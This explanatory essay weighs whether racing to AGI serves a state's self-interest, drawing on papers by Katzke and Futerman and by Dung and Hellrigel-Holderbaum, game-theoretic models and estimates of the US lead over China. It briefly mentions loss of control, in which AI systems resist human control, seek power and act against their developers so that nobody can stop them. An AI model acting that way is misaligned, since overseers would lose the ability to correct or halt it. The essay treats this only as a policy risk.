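# Is Racing to AGI in a State's Own Interest Once the Risks Are Counted?

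## The decision and the case for racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at practically all cognitive work. Some officials, AI executives and writers argue that a powerful state, usually the United States, should build AGI before its rivals do, because the first to build it could dominate everyone else. A state is racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI first and it accepts some loss of safety to do so. The alternative, restraint, simply means not racing. A restrained state may still develop AI and use it widely, including in its armed forces and hospitals.

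Two papers argue that racing to AGI is a mistake even for a purely self-interested state. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that make a race look necessary also make it self-defeating. A technology able to overpower any army would tempt rivals to attack, might escape its makers' control, and would free its owners from every domestic check on their power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing serves no state's interest because it raises several catastrophic risks, even the winner may not achieve domination, and cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, is a safer alternative. Both papers grant most of the racers' premises for the sake of argument, and in doing so state the case for racing more precisely than its supporters usually do.

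### What a race is for

A state could race to build AGI or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at practically all cognitive work. Katzke and Futerman write about a race to superintelligence because they think it is the clearest candidate for a military advantage that no rival could counter. By contrast, they note that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from building it first. Definitions of AGI also vary enough that the boundary between the two is unclear. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defined AGI in 2024 as systems that equal or beat humans in every cognitive domain and, as MeriTalk reported, would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This is a much higher standard than matching a skilled professional. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the label as secondary and consider a system worth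 racing for if it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others, including nuclear powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a lead in technology and other areas sufficient for "complete world domination". The condition about nuclear powers matters most. The United States and China each hold back from all-out war because the other could retaliate by destroying cities, and Katzke and Futerman point out that AI gives a decisive advantage only if it removes that ability to retaliate.

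Racing also differs from the much more common wish to stay ahead in technology generally, because a race has a finish line. A government can want better chips, more productive factories and a stronger AI industry than its rival has without seeking a final victory. Katzke and Futerman judged at the end of 2024 that this was still the dominant view in US politics, and that it does not require a race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that states compete over the size of their economies but do not run a "GDP race", since no level of output ends the contest. Falling behind in such a contest is also less frightening, because a state can catch up later.

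In practice the two policies share many instruments, such as export controls on advanced chips. They differ when speed and safety conflict. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, a racing state gives priority to avoiding rules or voluntary limits that would slow its own frontier AI, and to slowing down everyone else's. A government that merely wants a general lead can accept a safety rule that delays its companies by a few months.

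The adviser is asking whether racing is in a state's self-interest, meaning its own survival, security and prosperity. Whether the state morally ought to race is a separate question. Someone convinced that an American victory would be far better for the world than a Chinese one might want the United States to race even if racing harmed it, and a cosmopolitan might want it to hold back even if racing served its interests. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the two standards lead to different answers. Suppose US leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they don't, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build one and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers subjection to a rival as bad as extinction would build, because 10 percent is the lower risk.

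Someone who speaks for humanity may well refuse, because the 10 percent threatens everybody's survival while part of the 20 percent would leave people alive under Chinese power. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned this way about the possibility that the first atomic test would vaporize the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The self-interested case for racing is easier to defend, because its defenders need to show only that their country would be worse off under somebody else's world domination, not that it would use its own well.

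### Four assumptions

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the case for racing to four assumptions, the first of which is that AGI is feasible soon. Few governments would reorganise their policy around AGI if it were fifty years away. By 2025 the heads of three leading AI companies had said it was near. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026". Sam Altman of OpenAI was confident that his company knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI "probably three to five years away". These executives have a commercial interest in such forecasts, but people outside the companies have made equally bold ones.

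The case for racing also requires that AGI give a decisive strategic advantage to whoever controls it while competitors do not. The argument is that AGI could automate most or all work, including research. Large groups of such systems working together would speed up economic growth and invention and improve a government's decisions. Economic and technological superiority on that scale would then lead to military superiority. Katzke and Futerman add that the military gain has to come fast, as it did with the atomic bomb, because rivals can match a slow gain or attack before it is complete. Critics doubt both the speed and the size of the gain, but if the reasoning holds, coming second in AGI differs in kind from coming second in space or in semiconductors.

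The case also assumes that a state's security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds the advantage. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to dominate the world forever, abolish free elections and make surveillance permanent. An essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz states: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". The argument needs only a weaker claim, that even a victor with no plans for conquest could at any time impose its will on a state that had lost the means to resist. No general staff would accept such vulnerability if it could avoid it.

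Finally, the case for racing requires a rival that is already racing or likely to start. Without one, the United States could take its time. Proponents have China in mind, although a Brookings Institution scholar told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan, 2026).

The case is much weaker if any of these assumptions fails, but its supporters do not need to be certain of any of them. Governments spend heavily to guard against defeats they think unlikely. If the defeat would be permanent, even a modest probability that all four assumptions hold could justify a very large effort. Katzke and Futerman place this reasoning within defensive realism, the theory that states act above all to prevent threats to their own survival. A state with this motive races to avoid being dominated and need not want an empire. The argument works only if the effort does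 not itself cause something as bad as the defeat, and the whole dispute is about whether that condition holds.

### Three reasons not to wait

Many proponents of racing accept that AGI could be dangerous. The standard worry is that badly designed systems might resist human control and seek power. The usual reply is that developers should solve the alignment problem (making AI act as its designers and users intend) and build only aligned systems. The obvious objection is that a state in a hurry will skimp on this work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also collect three further arguments against the idea that going slower would be better.

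One argument for racing is that AGI would bring large benefits, and that it is better to have them early. If AGI can transform an economy, it can probably also cure diseases, counteract ageing and help people and institutions make good decisions. Each year of delay would then mean more deaths and less wealth. This is a serious reason to develop AGI quickly, but a weaker reason to develop it before other countries do, because it would apply just as much if the United States had no rivals, and a country can use a cure discovered elsewhere.

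The argument from safety research matters more to the decision because it challenges the main benefit of slowing down. To learn how to control human-level AI, researchers need to study systems near that level, since findings on weaker models may not carry over. Capable systems can also do some of the research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align stronger systems, though it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. Google DeepMind's published approach to safety also relies on future AI to improve human oversight or even replace it. If progress in safety mostly follows progress in the models, a state that delays its models by a year also delays its safety research by much of a year, so it gains little from waiting.

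AI may also speed up AI research. Better systems would make research faster, faster research would produce better systems, and this loop could become an intelligence explosion. That prospect supports two of the racer's four assumptions. The loop would bring AGI nearer, and it would make a decisive advantage more plausible, because a lead of a few months at the start might widen into a gap that nobody could close. It also gives the race a deadline, since on this view the race is decided well before the most powerful systems exist. The idea now shapes trade policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, puts recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop, at the center of the US debate over whether to enforce controls on chips and computing power strictly or trade them away in negotiations with China.

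### Who has made the case, and where they stand now

The best-known statement of the case for racing is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons, wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and concluded that the survival of the free world was at stake. The series is written as a forecast of the coming decade and reportedly found readers in US policy circles. Both critical papers treat it as the main argument to answer.

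Five months later the idea reached an official document. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, the first of its 32 recommendations. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and it cost around $30 billion in today's money. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* reports that the commission stressed partnerships between government and industry but gave no investment strategy. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He argued that everyone seemed to be heading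 towards AGI, so the United States had to move first.

The commission's later work leans towards the general technological lead. Its 2025 report urged Congress to set up a large quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but argues that China could build an AI advantage out of its factories and the data they generate, even if US controls on computing power succeed. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, released on November 18 with Kuiken now vice chair, has chapters on Chinese data policy and on China's effort to control every layer of AI from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's summary of the report, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mentions no AGI programme. The AI proposals it lists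 include security reviews for Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in sensitive uses, and a requirement that exporters of advanced AI chips to China certify that the sale takes no capacity that the United States needs.

Among company heads, Amodei gave the fullest version of the case for racing. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called on a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting form of the position the United States held when the Soviet Union collapsed. Altman similarly argued that a democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. OpenAI has also cited the race with China to argue against some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, so the case for racing can also serve a company's business interests.

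Both executives had changed their emphasis by the autumn of 2026. Superville and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, that on September 12 Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and that Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) suggests that the appeal was for worldwide limits. This need not be a reversal, since a person can want democracies to stay ahead and also want everybody to go slower. But it does mean that two prominent advocates of getting to AGI first no longer treat maximum speed as the way to do it.

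The US government has been steadier. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". This wording leaves open what counts as winning, so it could describe a contest for general leadership as well as a race to AGI. President Donald Trump answered Amodei's appeal a day later by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it so. In his view, winning would itself help to deal with the risks. He sounded more flexible in early November. Asked on CBS's *60 Minutes* whether the country should accept AI's dangers to stay ahead of China, he called them manageable and said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position". Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to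 guardrails* (2026) noted that the extent of any safeguards remained unclear.

A policy that accepts safeguards only until they endanger the country's standing comes close to racing. How close depends on how much ground the country would give up for those safeguards, and avoiding a deep second place, taken literally, is a looser condition than staying first. Observers have disagreed on whether the US is racing. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a short version of Katzke and Futerman's paper, cited as evidence of a race new export controls on chips and models, a presidential order on AI infrastructure, and Stargate, a private data-centre venture whose investors had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded later the same year that no race to AGI was under way. They argued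 that if there were one, governments would be putting far more of their own money into frontier AI, and researchers would not move so freely between rival laboratories and countries.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Some supporters of racing add that the race is inevitable because neither side can risk staying out, even though each may regret taking part. This is a claim about the incentives each side faces, and game theory is a simple way to test it. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one side, given what both sides do. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for one side whatever the other does.

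Suppose two villages fish the same lake. Each can use small nets, which let the stock recover, or large nets, which bring in more fish this year. If both use small nets, each earns 3. If only one uses large nets, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. If both use large nets, the stock shrinks and each earns 1. Now suppose large nets also damage the spawning beds so badly that a village using them alone earns only 2.

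| The neighbour uses | Small nets earn | Large nets earn, beds unharmed | Large nets earn, beds damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small nets | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Large nets | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the beds are unharmed, large nets are the dominant strategy, because a village earns 4 rather than 3 by using them when its neighbour uses small nets, and 1 rather than 0 when its neighbour uses large ones. Both villages therefore switch to large nets and earn 1 each, although both would have earned 3 with small nets. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the beds are damaged, a village does better with small nets when its neighbour uses small nets, earning 3 rather than 2, but still does better with large nets when its neighbour uses large ones. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, a good one in which both villages use small nets and a bad one in which both use large nets.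 Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

The two dilemmas also need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to use small nets does little, because each village gains by breaking it even when the other keeps its word. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine. In the trust dilemma, neither village wants to cheat if it believes the other will keep its word, so a reliable way to inspect the nets may be enough. The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, treats AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman say it is a trust dilemma. In the lake example, the two dilemmas differ only in the payoff to a village that switches alone. The equivalent for AGI is what a state gains by racing while its rival holds back.

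An adviser therefore has to begin by estimating what winning would be worth. The next step is to estimate how much racing adds to the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them, and then to the risks of war with a rival and a seizure of power at home. With those estimates the adviser can fill in a payoff table for AGI and see whether racing is dominant. The table takes the rival's choice as fixed, so the adviser also has to ask what to do if the rival will race regardless, and how much the state's own racing makes the rival more likely to race. Finally, the adviser has to compare racing with deterrence, an agreement and a deliberate slowdown, because racing could be better than simply holding back and still be worse than these other policies.

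## Estimating what winning the race would be worth

The prize in an AGI race is domination, and an adviser can estimate its worth by multiplying four numbers: the chance that the state finishes first, the chance that its lead is then large enough to let it dominate everyone else, the chance that it controls the AI behind the lead, and the value of dominating. Each chance is conditional on the earlier conditions being met. A state that finishes first still doesn't dominate if it loses control of its AI or if a rival builds one nearly as good a few weeks later.

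Suppose a government that races has a 70 percent chance of finishing first, a 50 percent chance that its lead is large enough, and an 80 percent chance of keeping control. It values domination at 100, on a scale where 0 is a world that nobody dominates. The prize is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 100, or 28. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how quickly fairly hopeful guesses shrink when multiplied. Racing adds less than that, because the state might finish first anyway. If it had a 50 percent chance of doing so while holding back, the prize would be worth 20 without a race, and racing would add only 8.

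### How large a lead has to be

Proponents of racing seem to assume there is a threshold level of AI that would let its owner dominate anyone with weaker AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what happens if progress is more continuous. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If no single step is decisive, reaching a given level first is worth little in itself, and the winner has to get many levels ahead before its rival can catch up.

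A lead over a nuclear-armed rival is large enough only if it removes the threat of retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon sees two ways to do that in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. The attacker could destroy the rival's nuclear forces before they launch, or build a defence that stops very nearly every warhead. Fearon thinks AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, is unlikely to make either possible.

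A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. AI could interpret far more sensor data than human analysts can, but the plan would still depend on thousands of pieces of equipment working as intended in an operation that nobody can test beforehand, so the attacker could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can also add decoys, and Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that combining all that sensor data may be too hard for any computer. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems would probably have only temporary effects, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or an overthrow of the government. A worried defender can also cut those systems off from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now.

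A rival can overwhelm missile defences with decoys and with hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or it can switch to weapons other than missiles. Russian concern about American missile defences appears to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences would not stop.

Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The United States is vastly richer than North Korea and has thousands more warheads, yet it can't safely invade, and its superiority has not noticeably helped it to stop the North Korean weapons programme. Before nuclear weapons, a country of North Korea's size without a strong ally would have been almost helpless against a determined great power.

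This argument is convincing if the rival has time to respond, but weaker if the leap takes only months, because new submarines and hardened communications take years to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that AI-based intelligence work may make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to find. Fearon allows one exception, AI that could control the minds of the people who run an arsenal, and admits not knowing whether one side could use AGI to disable the other's military networks while protecting its own. An adviser might reasonably estimate a low chance of dominating the United States, Russia or China and a much higher chance of dominating a state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

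### Invention, spread and self-improvement

The history of earlier technologies is another reason to doubt that being first is enough. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how general-purpose technologies such as electricity affected military strength, and thought it rather unlikely that states could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. A general-purpose technology strengthens an army mostly by spreading through the economy that supplies it. This takes a long time, and other countries adopt the technology in the meantime. Katzke and Futerman rely on the same work when they argue that rivals can match a gain that comes slowly.

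On this view, a country's strength depends heavily on how many of the most important weapons, such as drones, it can field, and even a brilliant AI system doesn't produce drones by itself. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Fearon adds that even with a perfect design for a drone swarm, a country would still have to procure the drones, build them and train people to use them before they could help win a battle. That involves thousands of small decisions, which plenty of people will disagree about. Early and skilful use also matters. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and it had bought many of them abroad.

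The best reply is that AI, unlike electric motors, might design better versions of itself, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose a rival is six months behind when AI takes over most AI research, and progress then becomes ten times faster. Even if the rival stays six months behind, that gap now represents five years of progress at the old rate. The leader's lead in time might also grow if its better system makes its research faster than the rival's.

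Whether this would happen depends on how long the gains keep coming. Miles Brundage and a co-author have pointed to diminishing returns, with each further improvement taking more computing power and data than the last, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that gains in algorithms, the methods for training AI, may escape this limit. But those gains might diminish too, and nobody yet knows how quickly. It also matters whether the loop needs only better software or also better chips, which have to be made in factories.

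Even if AI speeds up its own development very quickly, a state with a six-month lead has only six months to turn superior software into the means of disarming a nuclear power before its rival reaches the level where the leader started. Much of that work is physical, so the leader needs AI to speed up manufacturing and deployment as well as research, which is a stronger assumption than an intelligence explosion alone.

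The loop also links the chance of a large enough lead to the chance of control, which an adviser might otherwise estimate separately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast progress makes loss of control more likely, so the conditions that create a long lead also make it less likely that anyone stays in control. If, in the illustrative calculation, an intelligence explosion raises the chance of a large enough lead from 50 to 80 percent but lowers the chance of control from 80 to 40 percent, the prize falls from 28 to about 22.

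### How leads shrink

A rival that is falling behind can steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that are set in training and needed to run the model. In 2024, RAND published a scale of five security levels for weights. Levels 1 and 2 protect against amateurs and opportunistic professionals, level 3 against criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 4 against routine operations by the most capable states. Level 5 protects against those states when the theft is among their top priorities, as it presumably would be in an AGI race.

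Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at security levels 2 to 3, and that no quick fix over a few months would raise them to 4 or 5. At those levels, a well-resourced state could steal a leading model if it tried hard enough. AI may help both the companies' defences and the thieves, and it is unknown which will gain more. A government deciding whether to race should inspect the companies' security itself rather than rely on the 2025 estimate. If their security is still at level 3, a state that spends heavily to get ahead may be paying for its rival's progress as well.

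A stolen model is less useful to a state that lacks the skill to improve it or the chips to run it. A state with a ninth of the leader's computing power can run only about a ninth as many copies. Theft can therefore give a state a model as good as the leader's, but with fewer chips the state will still get less work out of it.

Distillation is cheaper than theft. A developer sends large numbers of questions to a competitor's model through the ordinary paid service and trains its own model on the answers. Some American companies have accused Chinese companies of doing this. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, and gives a possible lag of up to nine months. If ending distillation would set those laboratories back, some of their earlier progress came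 from American models.

Governments don't need deception to obtain models that are published openly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Any government with enough chips can download and run these open models. Unless open developers fall behind or stop publishing, a lead over the rest of the world can't be much longer than the time it takes someone to release a comparable open model.

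Finally, a rival can sabotage the leader. Cyberattacks or missiles aimed at a data centre could stop work there almost immediately, and a state that expected to lose its independence would have strong reasons to consider both. It is less clear how well sabotage would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars between states with advanced cyber forces.

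### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates of the American lead over China fall between four and nine months. The most detailed comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, lagged by about eight months. It used a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each task and the capability of each AI system, based on which tasks 35 models solved or failed across 16 benchmarks. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro in capability was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

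On the same scale, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

How far DeepSeek appears to trail American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. It did much worse on tests that CAISI added, whose questions were not public. CAISI is part of the US government, which would like to be ahead, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations.

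Later measurements mostly agree. In July, CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In November the writer Dan Wang put the lag at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

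Other reports describe a lead that has almost gone. Business Today (2026) reported that the gap had "effectively closed" according to Stanford University's AI Index, with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent in October. These percentages and estimates of the lead in months can both be accurate, because the percentage gap depends on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent on one mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a set of difficult cybersecurity problems the scores were 32 and 71. A decisive advantage would depend on performance on hard problems, where models with similar scores on easy tests may be far apart.

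The reaction to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, shows the same problem. The model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website), and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its title on that kind of result. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks, which matter more for military use. An adviser should probably use seven or eight months as a working figure for the American lead in released models. These measurements don't cover the better systems that leading laboratories may have in private.

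A seven-month lead is modest. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven months of progress is about eight points, which Epoch AI describes as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is hard to see how a country with GPT-5.5 could disarm a nuclear power that had GPT-5. The United States' lead is closer to 30 capability levels against 29 than to 30 against 15.

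The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Wang puts it at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at nine to one. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compared the leading chip designers by multiplying the performance of each chip by the number produced, and estimated that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Their ratio is higher partly because it compares the output of two companies, while a national total also includes imported chips and those of other manufacturers.

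Parrack argues that computing power will matter more as AI improves. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and later more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If that is right, the gap in months understates how far ahead the United States could get once AI does most of the research. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis suggests that the gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to speed up development. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies keep theirs apart. Each American company might then have little or no advantage over the Chinese effort.

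So the evidence supports an argument for racing based on the future rather than the present lead. Someone who accepts Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence might still cut the chance of a large enough lead from 50 percent to 10 percent. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the prize falls from 28 to 5.6, and racing adds 1.6 to it instead of 8.

### What second place costs

The calculation so far leaves out the defensive motive for racing, the fear of being dominated by a rival. Suppose the rival finishes first whenever the state does not, has the same chances of a large enough lead and of keeping control, and would impose an outcome worth −100 to the state. With the original numbers, the chance of subjugation is 20 percent if the state holds back and 12 percent if it races. That reduction in risk is worth another 8, which brings the total gain from racing to 16. A government that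 regards subjugation as five times as bad would value the reduction at 40, and might put almost no value on dominating others.

But anyone who doubts that winning would let the United States dominate China has to be equally doubtful that winning would let China dominate the United States. If the winner has only a 10 percent chance of gaining a large enough lead, the total gain falls from 16 to 3.2. The chance may be lower still if China wins, because its lead would rest on far less computing power and would be easier to overtake. Second place is therefore more dangerous for China than for the United States. This difference would shrink if export controls failed or if the United States let its own computing capacity stagnate.

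If nobody gains a decisive advantage, the mildest consequence of coming second is getting the benefits later and paying someone else for them. The leading country's companies earn more, and as Wang notes of the United States, the revenue and chips attract talented researchers, including many from China. The leader may also shape the rules by which others use AI. An Anthropic paper on two scenarios for 2028 describes one in which authoritarian governments set those rules and the best models automate repression on a large scale. That would be a serious loss for democracies even without an invasion, but they could still try to reverse it.

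Fearon accepts that being the first to use AGI well on the battlefield might let a state seize disputed territory, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But a state with this advantage has far fewer options against the homeland of a nuclear power. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with weaker conventional forces can still outbid the other if it cares more about what is at stake, and a state usually cares more about its own survival than a rival cares about ending it. A nuclear-armed runner-up can therefore protect itself from conquest and the most extreme demands, but only by accepting some risk of nuclear war. A runner-up without nuclear weapons can't do this and may depend on a nuclear-armed ally.

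Subjugation is the most extreme outcome for the losers, and it requires the winner to gain a decisive advantage, the chance of which the adviser has already estimated. Without that advantage, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the losing states are, at least together, too strong for the winner to dominate. Coming second would then be more like a decade-long setback for a great power than a permanent defeat.

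A country can enjoy most of AGI's benefits without building it first, so the estimate should include only what the country would lose by coming second. Suppose AGI would add $1 trillion a year to the national economy, and coming second would delay it by one year. Over 20 years, without discounting, the country would gain $20 trillion if it came first and $19 trillion if it came second. Being first is therefore worth $1 trillion, plus any extra profit the leader can make from others. The full $20 trillion is at stake only if the winner would keep the technology from the loser for good. A winner able to do that would already have a decisive advantage, and the estimate includes that loss under subjugation.

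## Estimating how much racing adds to the risk of losing control

Only the risk that racing adds should count against racing. If an adviser sees a 10 percent chance that somebody loses control of AGI while the state holds back, and a 15 percent chance if it races, racing adds 5 percentage points of risk. The other 10 points are a reason to worry about AGI but don't favour either policy. The estimate has to cover accidents in any country, because AI that escaped control abroad could do just as much harm at home.

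Under this rule, critics can't attribute the whole danger of superintelligence to racing, and supporters can't assume that a state is as likely to keep control in a race as without one. The illustrative calculation of the prize was based on that assumption and used 80 percent in both cases. If holding back raised the chance of control to 90 percent, the prize would be worth 22.5 without a race instead of 20, and racing would add 5.5 instead of 8. The threat to the state's survival matters more than the smaller prize. Katzke and Futerman point out that if an AI could defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it.

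### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition erodes safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

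A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The simplest version has n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The cut therefore gains the team εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams have no reason to cut further once the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than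 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams and the same values of enmity and μ, the risk is 80 percent. The table applies the model's formulas to these and two other cases, and also to teams that know more about each other.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
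|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. So does a higher μ, which means that skill matters more to the outcome and skimping on safety gains a team less. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

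The surprising result is that the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety.

The case for racing depends on the belief that a rival's victory would be very bad, and in Armstrong and his co-authors' model, that belief also makes the race more dangerous. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction has an enmity of 1, the highest value they considered and the one at which the race is most dangerous.

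The model can also separate the risk that one side adds from the risk of the race as a whole. If one of the two teams in the 50 percent case switches to complete safety and the other changes nothing, the careful team wins one time in eight, and the risk of disaster falls only to about 44 percent. One team's corner-cutting therefore adds about 6 percentage points to the risk, compared with 50 for both teams' combined.

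These percentages follow from values chosen for convenience, so they aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that safety work slows developers down. Some of it does, such as long testing before a release. But customers want AI that follows instructions, so developers would do part of the safety work even if they cared only about winning.

### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and a better score only raises the chance of winning. They call the strength of this effect the decisiveness of the race. If decisiveness is low, a state that is well behind may still win, and skimping on safety gains little. If it is very high, the smallest lead wins, as in Armstrong's model. More decisive races are usually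 more dangerous.

The two states may also be safer if they know each other's capabilities. If they learn that they are far apart, both can relax, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main numerical example, with an enmity of 0.9, the second effect becomes stronger above a decisiveness of about 6. At that threshold, a lead of 0.1 in a race where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44 gives the leader roughly a 65 percent chance of winning.

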